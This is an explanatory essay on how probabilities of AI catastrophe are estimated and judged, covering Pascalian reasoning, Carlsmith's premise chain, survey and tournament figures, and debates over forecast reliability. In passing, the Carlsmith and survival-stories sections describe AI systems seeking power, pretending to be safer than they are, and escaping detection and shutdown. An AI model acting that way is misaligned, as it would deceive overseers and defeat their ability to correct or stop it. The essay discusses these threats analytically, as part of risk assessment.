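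Astronomical stakes are also hard to reconcile with a high P(doom). In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Thorstad considers a model in which humanity faces the same risk r in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of one century. Removing this century's risk entirely is therefore worth five times the value of a century if r is 20%, and 500 times if r is 0.2%. The more dangerous each century is, the sooner humanity will probably die out, and the less there is to gain by surviving this one. Someone who claims both a high risk and an astronomical future must also claim that the risk will soon fall and then stay low for a very long time.

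### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. According to Reflective Altruism, he sets the threshold at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion. Earlier, the Marquis de Condorcet recommended ignoring probabilities of around 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel recommended ignoring probabilities of 1 in a million.

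Pascal could keep his wallet under Monton's threshold, since 10⁻¹⁶ is below it, but the threshold would not rule out the story in Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is about to release a plague. The brewery that makes the descendant's beer is also developing the only vaccine, he says, and will lose its electricity unless someone buys another pint. The descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined 10⁻¹⁵, which is twice Monton's threshold. The stranger points out that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity survives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

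Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. This cuts the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, which is still a bargain for £2, so he buys the pint. The stranger then warns him that every choice he makes has some minuscule chance of causing extinction. Even driving to the shops could do it, if he hit an envoy about to conclude a peace treaty. Balfour's argument needs only published estimates of how many people could live in the future and the principle of maximizing expected value, with no appeal to magic.

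A higher threshold would protect Pascal in the pub, but any threshold has a more basic problem. Pruss (2022) describes a game that is clearly worth playing although every one of its outcomes is very improbable. A lottery with 10 quadrillion equally likely prizes, all worth more than the ticket, would be such a game. Someone who ignored each outcome below Monton's threshold would ignore every prize and see no reason to buy a ticket. They could instead stop ignoring outcomes once the combined probability of those ignored reached the threshold, but Pruss points out that they would then have to choose whether to begin with the best outcomes, the worst or those in the middle.

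*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests fixing this by grouping neighbouring outcomes together before applying the threshold. That solves the problem with the lottery, but the advice then depends on how the outcomes are grouped. Suppose that wearing a seat belt has a one in 10 million chance of saving a driver's life on any one trip. With Borel's threshold, the driver can ignore that chance every time and never wear the belt. Over 50,000 trips, however, the chance is about 1 in 200, which nobody would ignore. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that people who ignore improbable events will unavoidably act differently depending on how someone describes the world to them. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for choosing what to ignore either brings fanaticism back or leads to circular preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

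Kosonen also explains why fanaticism is hard to reject outright. In a thought experiment, the devil offers someone with a year to live ten happy years with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. The offer is worth taking. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², then a thousand with 0.999³, and each trade looks as good as the last. After 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is less than one in 10²¹. To avoid this, the person must at some point refuse a trade that would let them live ten times as long but cut their chance of surviving by a thousandth. Monton's threshold would stop them only after about 35,000 trades, when that chance was already close to zero.

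### Whose chance counts?

Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone, has disavowed multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts in arguments about existential risk. He argues that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, something else should have a larger chance of an equally great effect, and people should worry about that. He accepts that one more dollar for a large project may raise its chance of success only a tiny amount. He considers this Pascalian only if the whole project has a tiny chance of success and someone uses the size of the potential impact to shut down discussion.

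People already guard against some very small risks. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, though a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Reflective Altruism quotes, observe that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls wearing a helmet or a seat belt fanatical. They suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. The comparison shows that such a chance isn't too small to act on, but not that the figure is right, because the road and engine risks come from records of past accidents and the AI figure is a judgement.

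People who warn about AI often answer the charge of Pascalian reasoning by saying that P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high. According to an argument from April 2026, that reply fails because a choice is Pascalian if your own action has only a tiny chance of making the difference, however likely the disaster is. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger promises to make it land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you would be foolish to pay because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

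An individual and a government can therefore face the same danger but have very different chances of preventing it. If Greaves and MacAskill's figure is exactly right, and smaller sums reduce the risk in proportion, a $1,000 donation is a millionth as likely to prevent the catastrophe as $1 billion in spending.

| Choice | Chance of making the difference | Above Borel's threshold? | Above Monton's threshold? |
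|---|---|---|---|
| A government spends $1 billion | 10⁻⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| A donor gives $1,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | No | Yes |
| Pascal buys the pint | 10⁻¹⁵ | No | Yes |
| Pascal hands over his wallet | 10⁻¹⁶ | No | No |

Counting only the 8.3 billion people alive now, the government saves an expected 83,000 lives and the donor 0.083. Both pay about $12,000 per expected life, so their choices are equally good by expected value. Under Borel's threshold, the government should spend its money and the donor should not. But if a million donors each kept their money, they would together withhold the same $1 billion that the government should spend. The donor can reasonably answer that the threshold should apply to the joint effort, and Pascal's pint is not part of any such effort.

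But the assumption that a donation's effect is proportional to its size may be wrong. A small donation might change nothing, or pay for work that makes catastrophe more likely, and a careful donor would subtract the chance of harm from the chance of helping. According to the April argument, individuals have a large enough chance of making a difference because most readers are at most four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But being connected to those people through acquaintances doesn't necessarily give a reader influence over their decisions.

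A high P(doom) is a better reply when the question is what governments should do. If the risk is 10% and a policy would cut it by a tenth, the policy has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the risk is 1 in a million, the same policy has a 1 in 10 million chance. Governments therefore have good reason to ask both how large the risk is and how much of it they could remove.

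## Where do the numbers for AI catastrophe come from?

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from below 1% to above 90%. People arrive at them mainly by splitting the danger into steps and multiplying the probabilities of each step, by surveying AI researchers, or by holding tournaments in which forecasters debate one another.

### Multiplying the premises

Joe Carlsmith released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He divided the argument for the danger into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The AI systems he considers can beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

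| What happens by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
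| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. Humanity could lose power for good without dying out, so this is not a probability of extinction.

Carlsmith's two credences of 40% lower the figure the most. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power, but he is less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. A system might pretend to be safer than it is, but he calls that a fairly specific behaviour and expects developers to be looking for it. He also points out that $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humanity losing power altogether. People might respond properly after a disaster of that size.

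He describes the estimate as "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note doesn't include new credences for the premises, but raising just the two 40% figures to 57% would double the result.

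Multiplying the credences does not turn a possibility into a likely outcome, because Carlsmith keeps every condition and his answer is much lower than any of the credences he started with. If he exaggerates the risk, he does so in choosing the credences. He admits he has doubts about those, because detailed visions of the future seem to him usually wrong and the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried "hazily" to allow for both.

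### Multiplying the ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could come through safely. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

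They compare this to tossing up to four coins, where a single head saves everyone and humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. Suppose that each way of surviving has a 10% chance of working once the ones before it have failed. Each then fails with a probability of 0.9, and the chance that all four fail is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or about 66%.

If each of the four ways of avoiding doom has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Someone who puts most hope in AI having harmless goals might set the four chances at 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which gives a 21.6% probability of doom.

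The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this factor to survival, writing that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. Those chances are 99.99% for the optimist and about 34% for the pessimist, which differ by a factor of about three.

They conclude that the risk is at least 5% and challenge anyone who thinks it is lower. Suppose there is an 80% chance that science or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI. An optimist who puts the total risk below 5% must then be more than 75% confident that humanity would survive such AI if it appeared. The argument assumes that no one could reasonably give science or a ban more than an 80% chance. Someone who gives them 95% would put the risk at no more than 5%, even with no confidence in the remaining protections.

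Cappelen and colleagues say they want to shift the burden of proof. They write that people tend to call stories about destruction speculative, but that stories about survival may be just as speculative. The choice of story can greatly change the estimated risk. Someone who gives every speculative claim a credence of 10% would put the risk at one in a million using Carlsmith's six premises, but at 66% using the four ways of surviving. A 10% credence that humanity will ban dangerous research is also a 90% credence that it won't, so giving unfamiliar claims a low credence can be less cautious than it feels. A person with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either method.

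The estimates of 5% and 66% also differ partly because the two methods measure different things. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, which gives small risks time to add up. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 5% over fifty years and about 63% over a thousand. Cappelen and colleagues also define doom to include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a future in which AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

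This is also why they doubt that people could keep dangerous systems under control. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and it would have to work for millennia. One reply is that better AI could also improve safeguards, perhaps faster than the danger grows. They answer that new abilities would still sometimes outpace the safeguards, and that with enough of these dangerous periods, one would eventually be fatal. But if people improved the safeguards enough for the annual risk to keep falling, the total risk could stay small however long humanity lasted.

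### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised arguments with many steps under the name "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith takes the problem seriously and lists three ways it could affect his own estimate.

People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If the world has already built powerful AI, found it hard to make safe and suffered $1 trillion of damage, that is strong evidence that things are going badly, and the next credence should reflect it. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high credence, so each extra premise lowers the answer. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get past 51% with three premises, 26% with six or 7% with twelve, even if the same argument has just been split into more steps. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of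 his credences as a minimum for the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for routes that the premises miss.

He replies that short arguments can mislead too. When an argument has only one or two premises, people may overlook how many things have to go wrong, and some events do depend on many conditions. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He then restated it so that each premise described things going well, and kept the answer the same. He concedes that this is a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking with the original six premises.

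Bates collected a little evidence on the question in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 prize-contest essay. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, and the overall probability that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if anyone invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average overall answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

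The products were lower than the overall estimates, as we would expect if Yudkowsky's criticism is right. But people may instead exaggerate when they name a single overall figure, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is correct. Either way, the difference is small compared with the disagreements about the premises. Bates considered the multiplied and overall answers roughly the same.

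### Averaging over different views

Bates mainly argues that an average can hide how likely the risk is to be small. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and we think the probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average is 50% for each, and 12.5% for all three together.

There are eight equally likely combinations, however. In one of them, all three probabilities are 90% and the risk is 73%. In each of the other seven, at least one step is unlikely, and the risk is 8.1% or less. In four of those seven it is below 1%. The average risk is therefore 12.5%, although the chance that the real risk is lower than that is seven in eight. (This depends on the three doubts being unrelated. If all the probabilities are high or all are low, the average rises to 36.5%.)

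Bates used a more elaborate version of this method to reach a best estimate of 1.6%, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%. The people surveyed gave much higher figures, but Bates thinks intuition misleads people when they combine several uncertain steps.

A simpler example has just two models of the future. Someone gives a weight of 10% to a model in which the risk is 30%, and a weight of 90% to a model in which it is 0.01%. The average is

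0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 0.01% = 3.009%, or about 3%.

This person thinks the risk is probably one in ten thousand. Bates would say that the risk isn't 3% in either of the worlds the person might be living in.

The reply is that 3% is still the right figure for a bet. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 new machines for £10,000 each. The machines come from different makers, and each has a 10% chance of being a dangerous design that fails 30% of the time. Other designs fail 0.01% of the time. About 30 machines will fail, nearly all of them dangerous designs, and the insurer will pay out about £300,000. If it set premiums using each machine's most likely failure rate, 0.01%, it would charge £1 a machine and collect £1,000.

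The reasoning holds even though humanity has only one future to bet on. An insurer covering a single machine would still need to charge far more than £1. Someone who has to decide without learning more should use the average, but anyone who can find out which model is correct has reason to do that first. Bates recommends that funders spend much more on discovering whether the risk is high or low, for instance by studying whether AI will be easy to align with human aims. Bates doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible either. A person asked to donate bone marrow to a stranger would think very hard before accepting a 1.6% chance of dying.

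Averaging is also the step where a mere possibility could most easily become a substantial number. Almost all of the 3% comes from the 10% weight on the frightening model. At a weight of 1%, the average would be about 0.3%. The 3% is justified if someone has evidence for the 10%. But if they chose 10% only because nobody can rule the model out, the averaging makes a guess look like a calculation, and Thorstad's objection to modest-sounding numbers applies.

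### Asking AI researchers

The most frequently quoted figures come from AI Impacts, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied, or 21%. The 2023 survey received answers from 2,778 researchers, which appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

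AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

Survey respondents estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

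The rise in the median probably overstates how much opinion changed. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2% in 2023. If many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a slight change in opinion can double the median. In the latest survey, barely half of the respondents gave an estimate of 10% or higher. But a minority with very high estimates can pull the mean well above what most people believe.

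Small changes in wording can move some answers by decades. In 2016 AI Impacts asked most respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. It asked others a logically similar question, when machines could fully automate human labour, and the time to a 50% chance rose to 122 years. Portfolio reports that the gap persisted in the latest survey, with dates of 2042 and 2098. People with settled views should not give such different answers to nearly the same question.

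Answers about catastrophe depended less on how the questions were phrased. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%, depending on the wording, according to a passage IFLScience quotes from the study. When asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The median answer stayed at 5% when the question set a limit of 100 years. (IFLScience mistakenly calls this figure the mean.) Researchers may expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or they may just choose 5% to express a small but serious chance.

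Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts' survey framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts defends the survey in its *FAQ*, where its lead researcher argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

With a response rate of 10%, the survey's results could be heavily biased. The share of everyone invited who would give a probability of at least 10% could range from about 4%, if none of those who didn't respond would, to about 96%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone can't show where the true share falls between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. That could raise or lower the estimates of catastrophe, because a researcher who expects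 very capable AI might be more hopeful about it or more afraid of it. AI Impacts' researchers also think they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find people to survey.

Estimates may depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk on AI risk at Harvard University gave a mean probability of 50.5% before it started, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, but that may explain only part of the gap, because the question also differed slightly and more than two years had passed.

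Interviews with insiders have the same problem. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, interviewed twelve current and former employees of AI companies on video, including Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Nanda said the risk of extinction was at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

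Newer polls often measure something other than the risk of extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed over a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so we can infer very little about extinction from these results. Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith estimates cost about $160 billion, would meet the financial threshold.

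Another recent study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median but adds little support for it, because language models learn from human writing, including writing about AI risk, and may be repeating estimates from it.

### A forecasting tournament

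Surveys record what people think when asked, and few respondents have to defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to correct this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and 80 experts on the risks being forecast. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasons, tried to persuade one another and could then revise their numbers.

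The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the experts, and few people changed their minds.

In principle, people who share their evidence should move closer together. To go from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would have to learn a fact that is about eight times as likely to be true if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. An expert would need equally strong evidence to go from 3% to 0.38%. Evidently neither group found the arguments that strong. Perhaps the two groups started with different views about how often predictions of this sort come true, which no argument about AI in particular would change. The experts' estimates might also be higher because people who already fear a danger are more likely to spend their careers studying it. The superforecasters have the better record, but it comes from questions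 that were settled soon after they made their forecasts. The Institute has since checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts against what happened.

The tournament's figures are lower than those in AI Impacts' surveys partly because its question was narrower, covering only extinction before 2100. The surveys' main question also includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. Someone could consistently give 3% in the tournament and 10% in the survey if they thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors or come after 2100. The form of the answer can matter too, as the Institute found when it asked members of the public for odds of "1 in X" instead of percentages.

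The Institute returned to the subject in late spring 2026, asking about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr as *Bloomberg*, calls the Institute's polls the best attempt its writer knows of to forecast AI's effects. The article says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably won't, but that the chances are still worryingly high.

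## Can anyone tell whether such numbers are right?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. A government that wanted to use these figures would need a way to tell which to trust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a way to do this.

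Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would do if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Readers would want to see the evidence. People tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement because numbers usually come from some method, but a number can also be a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom because of forecasts of AI risk, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, but not to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them. A government that imposes such restrictions owes an explanation to the people who lose out, and it can't give one if the forecaster can't explain the forecast.

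### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right: past cases, a theory, or trust in the forecaster's judgement.

To forecast from past cases, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is a set of events similar enough to the one being forecast, such as the past accidents that car insurers rely on. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that this is a matter of degree, since nobody can prove that a reference class is the correct one. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that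 people could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their size increases, so they can estimate how often very large ones happen without having seen any. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on technology and politics, and nobody has a comparable model for those. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even if we knew the correct figure, we would not know from it whether people could control such an AI.

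Researchers can extrapolate in this way for some narrower questions about AI. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicted how often models would behave in ways that never appeared during testing. On a logarithmic scale, its method's average error was between a fifth and a quarter of that of the alternative it tried. This was possible because a developer can put thousands of questions to a model and measure how close it comes to a bad answer, which nobody can do with a civilisation.

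Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements in the 2022 tournament varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Even among the superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more while another quarter gave almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. For example, AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone, or it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

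A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replied that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers make those claims clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another. The manager also pointed to the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, when Joe Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" and Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen. The forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February.

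Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. The manager imagined someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which this person gives a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already makes the current risk at least one in 100,000. The manager seems to have missed this, but nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had only called the risk "tiny" and the attack "unlikely".

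Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, but they object that forecasts of extinction have little to support them. Forecasters of wars and elections can point to their track records. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes four large tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence services funded from 2011 to 2015 to find better ways of predicting unique events. Forecasters can't build a similar record on extinction, so any case for trusting their judgement about it has to rest on how well they have predicted other things.

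### Scoring a forecast

Researchers compare forecasters using a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The logarithmic score can be written as a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better under both rules.

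| Forecast for a rare event | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic penalty if it does | Brier penalty if it doesn't happen | Brier penalty if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no other forecasts can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring therefore penalizes forecasters heavily for underestimating rare events and hardly at all for overestimating them. Suppose the true probability is 1% and a forecaster says one in a million. This mistake adds about 0.08 to the logarithmic penalty on average. The reverse mistake, saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million, adds only about 0.01.

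The Brier score does not have this asymmetry. On average, a mistake worsens the score by the square of the gap between the forecast and the true probability, which is about 0.0001 in both cases. That is so small that either mistake is easy to miss among the scores on ordinary questions.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a different set of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before we could be 95% sure that F, the better forecaster, would also have the better score.

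The two differ only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%, and even there the difference is small. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's advantage per forecast, averaged over all events, is

- roughly ε², or 1 in 10,000, under the logarithmic score
- roughly ε³, or 1 in a million, under the Brier score.

Luck moves the score of a single forecast by about 0.3, far more than F's advantage. Its effect on the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. Shrinking it below F's advantage takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score and about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare events, nobody can detect it from the record.

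But much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events to forecast. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is at least 1%, so luck on those events doesn't affect the comparison. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough under either score. Only the 1,000 or so forecasts for events with a true probability below 1% matter. G gives each of these events a 1% chance, which implies that about ten will happen, but on average only five do.

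Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were correct, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When none of them happens, we have good reason to suspect that the forecasts are too high.

Statisticians are developing tests for forecasts of extreme outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts of extreme outcomes are reliable, so *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduces a separate check for them. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) discusses building such a check into the training of forecasting models. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation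 Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes measures that, unlike many standard ones, keep working as events become rarer.

The tests can therefore detect exaggeration about rare events in principle, but they can't establish whether an estimate of extinction is right. A forecaster might do well on 300 questions about floods, coups and bank failures and still be badly wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the example of someone who has an excellent record on elections and then announces that aliens are coming. The lack of a reference class, a set of similar past cases, is a more serious problem than the arithmetic of scoring.

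Waiting for the outcome won't let us check forecasts of extinction either, since nobody would be left to score one that came true. Researchers have tried to solve this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that people who can't coordinate will do best by working hard to find the truth and expecting others to do the same. This method worked as well as ordinary scoring when people forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Participants in a new tournament could also start from the published medians of the last one, and their agreement would then add no evidence.

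### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are inflated, mainly because of who makes them. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Anyone who believes this can reasonably fear that AI will do great harm. They add that a high P(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. They see a similar problem among forecasters, many of whom belong to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Existential risk is one of the movement's prominent causes.

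They also argue that a forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities has reason to report one near the top of the range, because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily. They specify in a footnote that the incentive is to report the average. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be correct would report 0.37%, almost four times the middle value. But reporting the average isn't an exaggeration, because it is also the right figure for a decision, as it was for the insurer with 1,000 machines.

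Psychologists have found a more ordinary cause of inflated estimates. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", in which errors in estimating probabilities near zero mostly push the estimates upwards. If the true probability is 0.1%, a careless guess can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points, but too high by ten or twenty.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern is consistent with bias. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. But part of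 the pattern could arise without bias, because someone who expects danger only from systems much more capable than today's would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones.

None of this shows how large the bias is, or even that the errors all point the same way. People who think AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work on it, which would lower the average risk estimate among AI researchers. The superforecasters' estimates were low despite their community's ties to effective altruism.

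### Does unreliability count against both sides?

Unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high. A reader made this objection in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which concludes that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could be confident about what would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader was happy to support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if it is high too.

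Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive, and they leave them out of the essay because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Those people use high estimates, so they have to justify them and answer any suspicion of bias. Narayanan and Kapoor say that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

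This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to produce evidence, but it isn't evidence about the risk. A court that acquits someone for lack of proof has not shown that they are innocent. The rule also doesn't support the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, which is itself a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend that claim in a later essay. People who fear AI can apply the same rule to AI companies, since a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

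### What happened to the short-term forecasts

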